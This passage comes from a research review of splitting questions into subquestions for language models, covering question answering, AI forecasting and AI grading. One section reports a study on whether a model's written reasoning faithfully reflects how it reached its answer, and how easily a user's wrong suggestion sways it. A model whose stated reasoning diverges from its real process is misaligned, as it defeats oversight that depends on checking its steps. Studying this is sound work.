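Ought (2020) then tried a stricter form of isolation, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the claim. Judges who had not read the review each assessed one step, for example whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

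Judges who saw only the claim classified 55% of the claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 65% when they saw quotations, and to 69% when the argument also had subclaims. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought chose the cutoffs for these figures after seeing the data, and other cutoffs lowered the 69% to as little as 55%. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether splitting beats direct judgment, because the baseline judges had no evidence. A fairer baseline would be one person reading the whole review.

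The errors show how a lack of context can mislead judges. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. The evidence for this meaning, such as a mention that one character had graduated from college, was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

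### Finding the step that fails

Ought later applied the approach to language models that answer questions about research papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which a developer starts with a simple decomposition, finds the step that causes most of the errors, and improves that step or splits it further. The table gives accuracy on papers the developers had set aside for testing.

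| Task | Test items | Baseline | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-technology papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In the baseline, one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from that paragraph alone, so these gains come from replacing a crude decomposition with a better one. For the placebo tasks, the researchers also tried putting the paper into a single prompt, which is closer to a direct answer. This scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was. The second figure is well below 65%, but the difference is only seven papers.

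Splitting the question was only one of several changes. On the language-technology papers, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding examples of good answers raised it to 69%. A simple search for words such as "placebo" identified the trials with placebos 94% of the time, almost as often as the final decomposition, though the search described them poorly.

The clearest benefit was that the developers could check which step had caused an error. In all 51 cases where the baseline wrongly answered that a paper did not mention whether participants kept to the treatment, the model had picked the wrong paragraph. The final answers alone would not have shown the developers that this was the step to fix.

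Splitting the text into paragraphs also caused errors, since a paragraph might describe a treatment group without naming the trial. Reppert and colleagues had a model add the missing context in brackets. With these additions, the same method's accuracy rose from 55% to 65% at identifying experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% at identifying treatment groups and from 61% to 54% at judging whether participants kept to the treatment.

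### More faithful reasoning, fewer correct answers

A person who checks a model's written steps learns little if the model reached its answer in some other way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether subquestions make reasoning more faithful, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

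One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With chain of thought, the model reasoned freely before answering. In another condition, it wrote and answered subquestions within a single call. With isolated subquestions, it wrote a list of subquestions, answered each in a new call, revised the list based on the answers, and then answered the original question.

The researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Separately, they had the user suggest a wrong answer.

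| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with examples in the prompt | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Isolated subquestions | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in isolation scored two points higher than answering directly but four points lower than chain of thought. Writing subquestions barely lowered the score by itself, so most of the four-point loss came from answering them in isolation. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, then repeated it with little change.

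But answering the subquestions in separate calls made the model much harder to mislead. A call containing only the question "When did Paramore form?" leaves out the user's wrong suggestion. The final call includes it, which may be why the suggestion still had some effect.

The results from inserting mistakes are harder to interpret. When the model answered subquestions in isolation, its final answer depended more on the written steps, which makes the steps more worth checking but also means that a real mistake does more damage. After each inserted mistake, the model generated the rest of its reasoning again. In some of the cases where the answer stayed the same, the model may have corrected the mistake, which is useful and not a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

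### Smaller gains in stronger models

Madhwal and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six sets. Each question required several facts, and the models could not search for information. In the direct condition, the model answered the question without being given subquestions. In the "assistive" condition, it received all the subquestions and answered them in one call. In the "incremental" condition, it answered each subquestion in an isolated call, as in the example about capitals. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so bad subquestions could not explain the errors.

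The table shows accuracy for six of the models, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Direct | Subquestions in one call | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 52% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 73% | 69% |

Subquestions raised the accuracy of the three weaker models by 7 to 12 points. They did not help the stronger models, and isolating the subquestions made the answers slightly worse. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all six sets when it answered the subquestions in isolation than when it answered them in one call. The researchers had supplied correct decompositions, so a system that writes its own would probably do no better.

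The weaker models may have known the facts but failed to combine them. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models got about 40% of the full questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that stronger models have learned to combine the facts on their own.

The experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from a simpler one. The direct prompt told models to answer briefly without showing any reasoning, so the weaker models had little chance to split the question. GPT-5.1, however, ran with medium reasoning effort and could have split the question in its hidden reasoning before answering. The one-call condition also included worked examples, unlike the direct condition, and these may account for some of the weaker models' gains.

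Subquestions cannot supply a fact that the model does not know. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born, it gave the right date directly. With subquestions, it named the wrong artist and gave that person's birthday. Subquestions helped when the model had to subtract Jackie Robinson's career home runs from Willie Mays's. Its direct answer was 142, but with subquestions it found 660 for Mays and 141 for Robinson and correctly answered 519.

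### Using disagreement to withhold an answer

Subquestions may also help catch wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues propose asking a model the same question directly and through subquestions, then replying "I don't know" when the final answers differ, because at least one of them is wrong.

Their figures for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, the hardest of the six sets for that model, show how this works. Out of 100 questions, the model answers about 54 correctly when asked directly. The direct answer and the one-call subquestions disagree on about 35. Withholding those answers removes roughly 26 wrong ones and 9 right ones, which leaves

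45 right answers out of 65, or about 70%.

The answers the user sees become more reliable, but a third of the questions go unanswered, and the user still sees 20 of the original 46 wrong answers.

 

When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its answer through subquestions, both were wrong 67% of the time. The direct answer was right in 18% of these cases and the subquestion answer in 15%, so switching to the subquestion answer would not help. Disagreement therefore shows that the model's knowledge is unreliable on that question, but not which answer to trust.

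The method also misses errors that the model makes both ways, much as averaging repeated estimates does not remove item-level error. On a dataset called CRAG, it caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better on that dataset, and the best results came from withholding any answer that failed either test.

Some of the reported figures overstate how strongly agreement between the two methods signals a correct answer. On one set of questions, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct answer was correct, the methods were 50 times as likely to agree as to disagree. But they agreed on 93% of all questions in that set, so the ratio would have been about 14 even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy.

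Strong models also may not need subquestions for this purpose. Another method asks the same direct question seven times and withholds the answer unless nearly all the replies match. Madhwal and colleagues compared the two using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method catches more wrong answers and withholds fewer right ones. Subquestions did much better for Llama 3.3 70B (0.89 against 0.67), but slightly worse for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.61 against 0.67), the only frontier model in that comparison. The researchers picked the best cutoff for the repeated questions afterwards, which favors that method. Both methods use about six times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

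### Separate calls and one long chain at equal compute

Extra computation can make splitting look better than it is. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared direct answers with five kinds of decomposition and found gains on some tasks, including math and programming. One method did well on every task but used about four times as many tokens as methods with implicit splitting. Another used ten times as many on a writing task.

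Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed the advantage of extra thinking by giving every method the same budget of thinking tokens. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several facts. A single call could use the whole budget for one chain of reasoning. In the multi-agent method closest to isolated subquestions, a planner wrote separate subtasks, several calls shared the budget to solve them, and a final call combined the results.

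With 500 thinking tokens, the single call averaged 39%, the separate subtasks 34%, and passing notes from one step to the next 38%. Splitting did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning under any method. At every larger budget, the single call was the best method or statistically tied with it.

The researchers explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single call can see, and M the notes that separate calls pass on. Because the calls produce M from C,

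I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Notes can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. However, this guarantees an advantage only to a model that makes perfect use of everything in front of it. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, and a separate call that sees only what it needs may then do better.

Other recent work supports that exception. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models a problem alone, alongside a second problem, or after a long passage of Shakespeare, and found that the extra material shortened their reasoning. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that models use fewer thinking tokens per task when a prompt contains more tasks, and that accuracy falls most on tasks that need long reasoning. But these tasks were unrelated. Subquestions of the same question often need one another's context,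 so isolating them has a drawback that these experiments do not measure.

Very small steps can work if the system also corrects errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each to a separate call. Over a million steps, an error rate of one in a million would leave only a 37% chance of a perfect run, so the system corrects errors and discards replies that look unreliable. This helps with errors that vary from call to call, but it would not help with a fact that the model gets wrong every time. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) argues that interference builds up within a single long context, but the right step size is unknown for most tasks, and the paper calls it an open question.

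## AI forecasts of future events: prompt tests, a subquestion trial and tournament records

Splitting a question into subquestions can improve a model's forecast by improving its judgment or by leading it to read more recent news. A model that researches four subquestions reads more news than one that researches only the main question, so its forecast may improve even if its judgment does not. Few experiments separate the two effects.

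### Prompts that ask for a breakdown

The simplest test changes only the instructions given to the models. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain control prompt on 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These models could not search the web, and their training data ended months before the outcomes. None was a reasoning model, which works through a question in hidden steps before replying.

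Three of the prompts used decomposition. The Fermi prompt instructed the model to identify the main components influencing the outcome, estimate each one and combine the estimates. The event decomposition prompt was for estimating the probability of each key event, and the time decomposition prompt was for estimating the probability in each period before the deadline. A Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start from a prior probability and revise it with each new piece of information.

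| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Standard deviation of forecasts | Change if the extra spread were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 0.185 | – |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | 0.221 | +0.015 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 0.204 | +0.007 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 0.207 | +0.009 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 0.220 | +0.014 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 0.250 | +0.028 |

Lower scores are better, so time decomposition improved forecasts slightly and the other two decomposition prompts made them slightly worse, but none of the three differences was significant. Only the Bayesian prompt and one that asked for five candidate answers (+0.033) had clear effects, and both made forecasts worse.

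The last column helps to explain the harm. All five prompts in the table made the models' forecasts more spread out. Adding random noise to a set of forecasts raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the noise, so for event decomposition noise alone would add

0.207² − 0.185² = 0.009.

By this rough calculation, the Bayesian prompt reduced accuracy about as much as random noise would, and the extra spread from event decomposition was not much better than noise. Chain of thought spread the forecasts as widely as the Fermi prompt did, but its Brier score was 0.019 lower. These models may have done better when they chose their own steps, although the gain from chain of thought was not significant after correcting for the number of prompts.

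The study was large enough to rule out a big benefit from the Fermi and event decomposition prompts on these questions. The 95% intervals run from about −0.002 to +0.018 for the Fermi prompt and from −0.004 to +0.018 for event decomposition. For time decomposition, the interval runs from −0.019 to +0.003, so a useful gain is still possible.

The forecasts also showed no sign of the drift toward low probabilities that the multiple-stage objection predicts. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt, 46.0% with event decomposition and 45.6% with the Fermi prompt. But many of the questions had no natural steps, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than on December 8. Decomposition is much better suited to a question like whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024. Averaging over both kinds of question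 can hide a benefit for one of them.

### A prompt that leaves out half the parts

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The results were largely the same for the new models. But the new prompts did not include the Fermi, event or time prompts, so the study gives little evidence about how those would affect a reasoning model.

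One of the 18 prompts did use a form of decomposition. It raised the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect in the main analysis. Experienced human forecasters had written the prompt for another project. Its instructions are to give odds for the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on a final answer.

This resembles splitting a probability by background events, but the prompt leaves out most of the components. In the bridge example, it would ask for the chance of an opening after a mild winter, but not for the chance of a mild winter or the chance of an opening after a harsh one. A model that lists mostly favorable developments will end up with several high numbers and no estimate of how likely those developments are or what happens without them. That may be why forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while each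 model's average across all prompts was between 41.5% and 44.8%. An experiment with a complete set of conditional questions could test this explanation.

Later work on prompts gives little reason to expect larger gains with stronger models. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, used software to search for better forecasting prompts. He found a significant improvement for the small model GPT-4.1-nano, a moderate one for GPT-4.1 and none for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a 2026 review of its research, Metaculus reported that prompts labeled "Bayesian" did badly again in two rounds of these tests, though on small samples. The prompt selected for GPT-4.1 then scored worse than the original on about 350 live questions. The software had selected it for agreement with the predictions of Metaculus users rather than for accuracy.

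### A trial with researched subquestions

Bosse and colleagues tested decomposition with newer models and web research. Gemini 3 Pro always made the final forecast using GPT-5's research on the main question. In one condition, it also received GPT-5's research and forecasts on the subquestions. In their test on 500 randomly chosen questions, adding the subquestions lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

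The subquestions produced a useful gain, more than half as large as the gain from replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster, which lowered the score by 0.015 on the full set of 1,499 questions. The evidence that the subquestions helped is fairly strong but not conclusive. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the forecasts with subquestions were ahead in 94.4% of the samples, slightly short of the usual standard for significance.

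The trial does not show that splitting the question caused the gain. The final forecaster received several times as many research reports as in the control condition. GPT-5 also researched the subquestions two days later, so it may have found newer articles. A fairer control would have given the main question the same amount of extra research on the same day.

The researchers' breakdown of the scores gives a clue about what changed. A Brier score consists of

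Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty.

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Someone who gave every question the overall rate of 29% would have no calibration error but also no refinement. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for both methods.

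| | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Without subquestions | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With subquestions | 0.008 | 0.083 |

The whole gain came from better calibration, and refinement got slightly worse. That would be surprising if extra news explained the gain, because news about particular events should mainly help a forecaster tell them apart. The subquestions may instead have corrected a general tendency to overestimate probabilities. All the models in the study did this on average, with mean forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A subquestion about whether a parliament will vote in time could remind the forecaster that such plans can be delayed.

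If so, Platt scaling may give the same benefit with much less work. In this method, a program learns from past questions how a forecaster's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies and adjusts new forecasts accordingly. Metaculus found that this lowered the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 for bots in two earlier tournaments. Those tournaments had different bots and questions, so we can't conclude that Platt scaling would have beaten the subquestions. A direct comparison would require recalibrating the forecasts made with and without subquestions, then checking whether the subquestions still helped.

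Luck may also have made the control look worse. Its calibration error was 0.026 on the 500 questions but 0.013 on the full set. If unusually few of the 500 events happened, for example, any method that lowered the forecasts would have scored better.

### More information or better structure

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of structure alone. The researchers collected evidence once for each question and compared two ways of using it. In the direct condition, a model read all the evidence together and gave a forecast. In the other, separate model calls each received the question and one piece of evidence, and judged how strongly that evidence supported each possible answer. A fixed formula then combined these judgments with a starting probability. The calls were isolated as in the subquestion experiments, but each assessed a piece of evidence instead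 of answering a subquestion.

Given the same evidence, combining separate judgments did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration. It still did better when the researchers equalized computation and gave both methods the same starting probability. Structuring the judgment this way can therefore help even when it adds no information. However, the test set mixed forecasts with questions whose answers the model only had to find, so the result does not measure forecasting alone.

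If five news sites repeat one report and the formula multiplies in the evidence from all five, the forecast would be far too confident, which is the problem of correlated errors again. To prevent this, LEAP groups evidence that shares a source and keeps one item from each group. A model that reads all the articles together might detect the repetition without this step.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested a more ambitious system called AuditForecast. Its agent first looks for a quantitative model that fits the question, such as a model of price movements for a question about a stock, then collects the inputs and computes a base probability. Next, it lists factors the model leaves out and gives each a multiplier. A program applies these multipliers to the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it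 doesn't.

Suppose that one in four bridges of a certain kind opens on time, so the odds are 1 to 3. An experienced builder might double the odds, and early funding might raise them by half:

odds = 1/3 × 2 × 1.5 = 1, so the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%.

If the town got its funding early because it had hired an experienced builder, the two factors would overlap, and the correct answer would be closer to 40%. AuditForecast requires the agent to merge or drop overlapping factors, but this works only if the agent recognizes the overlap.

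The researchers compared AuditForecast with an agent that searched freely, discussed the evidence in prose and chose a probability. The table gives Brier scores on questions that closed in April and May 2026 on two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi.

| Model | Market | Free search | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 |
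| GPT-5.4 mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 |

AuditForecast improved every score, and on Polymarket it made GPT-5.4 mini more accurate than the full GPT-5.4 with free search. It did much better than prompts telling a model to "think like a Bayesian", although the arithmetic is similar. But AuditForecast also directs the search toward primary sources and calculates with code. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, it improved the score by 0.034 on cryptocurrency questions, where a price model is useful, but by only 0.002 on sports. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good data and a suitable model.

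The results were less consistent on a third set of questions, FutureX. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.127 to 0.092, but more than half of that improvement came from about a tenth of the questions. GPT-5.4 mini's score hardly changed.

A fixed rule can also produce an absurd answer from plausible parts. In an example from *CHAIN* (2026), a program combined 39 chains of causes that could lead to an event, assuming that the event happens unless every chain fails, and got a probability of 0.99999. If the chains were independent, a chance of about 26% for each would be enough to produce this result (1 − 0.74³⁹ ≈ 0.99999). But chains leading to the same event usually share causes, so combining 39 of them as if they were independent can make almost any event look certain.

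The event happened, and a direct forecast had given it only a 35% chance, so the rule pointed in the right direction. The system gave the rule a weight of 0.6 and a model's own estimate of 60% a weight of 0.4, for a final forecast of 84%. Blending the two limits the damage when the chains are wrong, but one successful example does not show how often it helps.

### Choosing the right subquestions

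Extra research helps most when the subquestions concern facts that could change the forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can name such facts in advance. They call a subquestion a crux if a model's repeated forecasts disagree on it and its answer could have changed the conclusion.

For 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, read scouting reports on both teams and predicted the cruxes, meaning the facts that forecasts of the game would disagree on. To find the real cruxes, the researchers had it forecast each game nine times from the same reports and compared every pair of forecasts. For Iowa State against Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might matter. One of the facts its forecasts disagreed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Overall,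 the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. The result was similar for 15 questions about world events, although there the model predicting the cruxes had not seen the news that the forecasters found.

This suggests that a model's first list of subquestions poorly predicts what its forecast will depend on. The list could still be useful, because it may include a question about a mistaken belief that every forecast shares. Such a belief causes no disagreement, so it doesn't show up as a crux, yet correcting it could improve the forecast more than anything else. Comparing repeated forecasts reveals random error but, like averaging repeated estimates, misses item-level error.

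A system could make several forecasts first and then research the cruxes, the facts on which they differ. One bot builder in the interviews described below did this, and their bot finished in the top 15 of a tournament. Looking for cruxes in a single forecast takes less work, but Reber and colleagues found that it misses many of them.

### Tournament records and builders' advice

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, forecast without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Metaculus gives each forecast a peer score, which is positive when the forecast is better than those of the other participants. It then asks the builders how their bots work.

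In the spring survey, Metaculus found that bots that researched subquestions tended to score higher, with a correlation of +0.24 among 41 bots. That correlation would account for about 6% of the variation in scores, and with so few bots its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.07 to +0.51. Metaculus tested 33 features, and none was close to significant after correction for the number of tests. Subquestion research had a q value of 0.475, and a value below 0.05 would count as significant.

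Even a firm correlation would not show that subquestions help, because builders who spent more hours on their bots also tended to score higher (+0.32) and may be more likely to add subquestions. Bots that collected data directly from web pages also tended to score higher (+0.33), as did those whose builders focused more on research than on reasoning. These correlations suggest that information matters more than structure, but they are just as uncertain.

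Such figures are weak evidence because they changed substantially between seasons. Among prize winners in fall 2025, Metaculus found correlations of +0.48 for bots that capped extreme forecasts and +0.38 for those that calculated base rates explicitly. In the spring survey, which also included bots that won nothing, the correlations were −0.03 and +0.02, respectively.

Bot builders often recommend simplicity. Among 37 replies that Metaculus published, one described a bot with 13 roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several analysts. Its builder cut it down to two models with fixed weights and concluded that the extra roles had not been worthwhile. Another builder came 20th in the fall with a simple bot, added many features for the spring and dropped to about 63rd. But one of those features made the bot skip questions when it found too little research, which may have lost it points.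 Few builders tested one change at a time, so most could not tell which feature had lowered their scores.

*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots. One builder had six bots forecast low, middle and high scenarios, then split each of those into three again, for a total of 54 predictions. This system was among the less successful in the group. Another builder, whose bot finished in the top five, called complexity "unintuitively bad" and found that elaborate additions usually did worse than letting the model work on its own. Because all 15 builders had won prizes, the interviews cannot show whether bots that won no prize were more complex.

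The same top-five builder gave an example that closely resembles decomposition. The question was how many cities a website would list. The bot counted 29 dots on an image of the page, found that the page dated from 2022, looked up the author and found that they had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. It concluded that a new entry was very unlikely and gave 29 a 90% probability. The bot had answered several subquestions, but each one arose from the answer to the last, and nobody had listed them in advance. The advice to keep bots simple may therefore apply more to fixed procedures than to splitting a question.

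After the fall tournament, Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, the program built around it matters much more. The top five bots with such programs beat comparable single-prompt bots by 5 to 11 points per question. That gap exaggerates the advantage, because the five were chosen after the results were known and some were probably lucky. The programs also handle searching, repeated forecasts and error checking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subquestions.

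### People forecasting with an AI assistant

AI forecasters have come close to the best human ones. On 99 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found no significant difference between a team of leading bots and a team of ten professionals, although nine of the professionals each outscored every bot. People can also use AI models as advisers, and could use them to split questions into parts.

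In the largest experiment on such advice, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. One group's assistant was designed to give high-quality forecasting advice, and another's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. The control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts and did not discuss predictions. The experiment did not test splitting questions into parts.

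People with either of the two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The deliberately flawed assistant helped almost as much as the good one, so most of the benefit probably did not come from sound forecasting methods. It may have come from a starting number, the stronger model's knowledge or the discussion.

One question strongly affected the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, which suggests that the quality of advice matters. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the two assistants differed in several ways. Measuring the effect of decomposition would require giving two groups the same model and information, and having the assistant split the question for only one group.

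## AI graders: scoring criterion by criterion or all at once

Tests of AI graders mostly measure agreement, either among the graders or between graders and people. Splitting a grade into criteria often increases agreement among the graders, but it does not always increase their agreement with people.

Psychologists have found that rating on separate criteria can make human raters more consistent. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have reviewers rate proposals this way because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. In response, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) tested it on conference presentations in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Raters gave each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Those who used the criteria agreed with one another more in four of the six sessions,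 and three of those differences were significant. They also agreed more about posters, but that difference was not significant. Combining five ratings cancels some random error, so consistency could improve even if nobody judged the talks any better.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which people rated colleges and job applicants. Participants preferred giving overall ratings to rating by parts. Yet with a set of 10 options, the ratings by parts matched participants' own choices between pairs of options more closely than the overall ratings did, an advantage that disappeared with 60 options.

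In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, which delays the overall judgment in a business decision until the parts have been assessed. A company considering an acquisition would list the main questions in advance, have people assess each one independently, and only then discuss the deal as a whole and decide by judgment rather than by a fixed rule.

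### How an AI model grades

An AI grader is a language model that receives a task, a piece of work and grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. The instructions usually include a rubric, or set of criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall score. An analytic rubric produces a score for each of several dimensions, such as organization and word choice. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a table has three columns.

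Per-criterion grading replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones, but the developer must then decide how to combine them. The developer must also decide whether the model judges all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. In a single call, the verdict on one criterion can influence the next, just as a teacher who likes an essay's opening may be lenient about its organization. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Separate calls prevent it but usually cost more, because the model must reread the work for every criterion.

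### Splitting the answer or the reference

Splitting can also make a judge miss a fault that it would catch when judging the answer as a whole. Zhang compared four ways of judging whether a reference text supports an answer. The judge could assess the whole answer, split the answer into claims and check each against the reference, split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each, or do both kinds of splitting. The table shows accuracy on 400 answers to questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers.

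| Judge | Overall judgment | Answer split | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 71.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer was 7 to 16 points less accurate than an overall judgment, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate. Nearly all the difference came from incomplete answers. When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it labeled only 16% of incomplete answers as incomplete.

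One of the questions concerns the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The reference covers both its passage by Congress and its ratification by the states, but the answer gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that splits the answer into claims finds only this one and confirms it, so it misses the omission. It would catch the omission by splitting the reference instead, because it would then check whether the answer mentions the amendment's passage.

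Telling the judge to consider completeness did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% when it split the answer into parts, with or without that instruction. It scored 88% to 94% when it judged the answer as a whole, depending on the version of the prompt.

Splitting the answer worked better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions. It was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than an overall judgment, and the difference was significant for two of the four judges. These misconceptions contradict the reference, so checking the answer's claims can expose them.

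On ASQA, the large advantage of splitting the reference depends on Zhang's strict standard of completeness, because a judge that splits the reference does almost exactly the check that standard requires. Zhang also labeled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that the strict standard had marked as incomplete, including the one about the 13th Amendment. By these looser labels, judges gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts when they split the answer, 52 or 53 when they judged it as a whole, and 50 to 52 when they split the reference.

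These differences are tiny and the labels come from one person, so the results do not show that splitting the answer is better in general, only that the best method can change with the standard. A judge that rejects a statement for leaving out something else is unsuitable for someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true.

### Instructions and essays

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, expected that analytic rubrics would bring AI graders closer to people, but found no consistent advantage. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders order every pair of responses. Without ties,

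τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs,

so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.

In one of their tests, human experts rated replies to instructions from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each reply met each requirement. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.536 on the overall ratings but only 0.167 on the yes-or-no questions.

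Huynh and colleagues suggest that their rule for combining the answers may be responsible. They scored each reply by its share of "yes" answers, which treats all requirements as equally important. If someone asks for a poem in French and gets one in English that meets the other four requirements, the poem scores 80%.

But this rule cannot explain most of the drop. Under the same rule, GPT-4o scored 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered each in a separate call. In the single call, its answers were heavily skewed toward "yes". Llama 3.1 70B similarly scored 0.166 in one call and 0.445 in separate calls.

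The remaining gap, between 0.464 and 0.536, may come partly from the measure. Huynh and colleagues appear to have compared the yes-or-no answers individually, without combining them. Many of the experts' answers are then tied, which lowers the highest possible τ. If the experts answered "yes" to 80% of the questions, a grader that gave every "yes" a higher probability than every "no" would score only

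√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.57.

For a five-point scale with all scores equally common, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.89.

A fairer comparison uses the experts' overall ratings as the target for both methods.

| Compared with the experts' overall ratings | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's overall rating | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Model's share of "yes" answers, separate calls | 0.474 | 0.421 |
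| Model's share of "yes" answers, one call | 0.340 | 0.183 |

Overall ratings still do best, but only slightly better than separate calls. How the answers are combined matters here, because the experts' own share of "yes" answers agreed with their overall ratings at only about 0.54. Even a model that answered every question exactly as the experts did would therefore have come no closer to their overall ratings than GPT-4o did with a single score.

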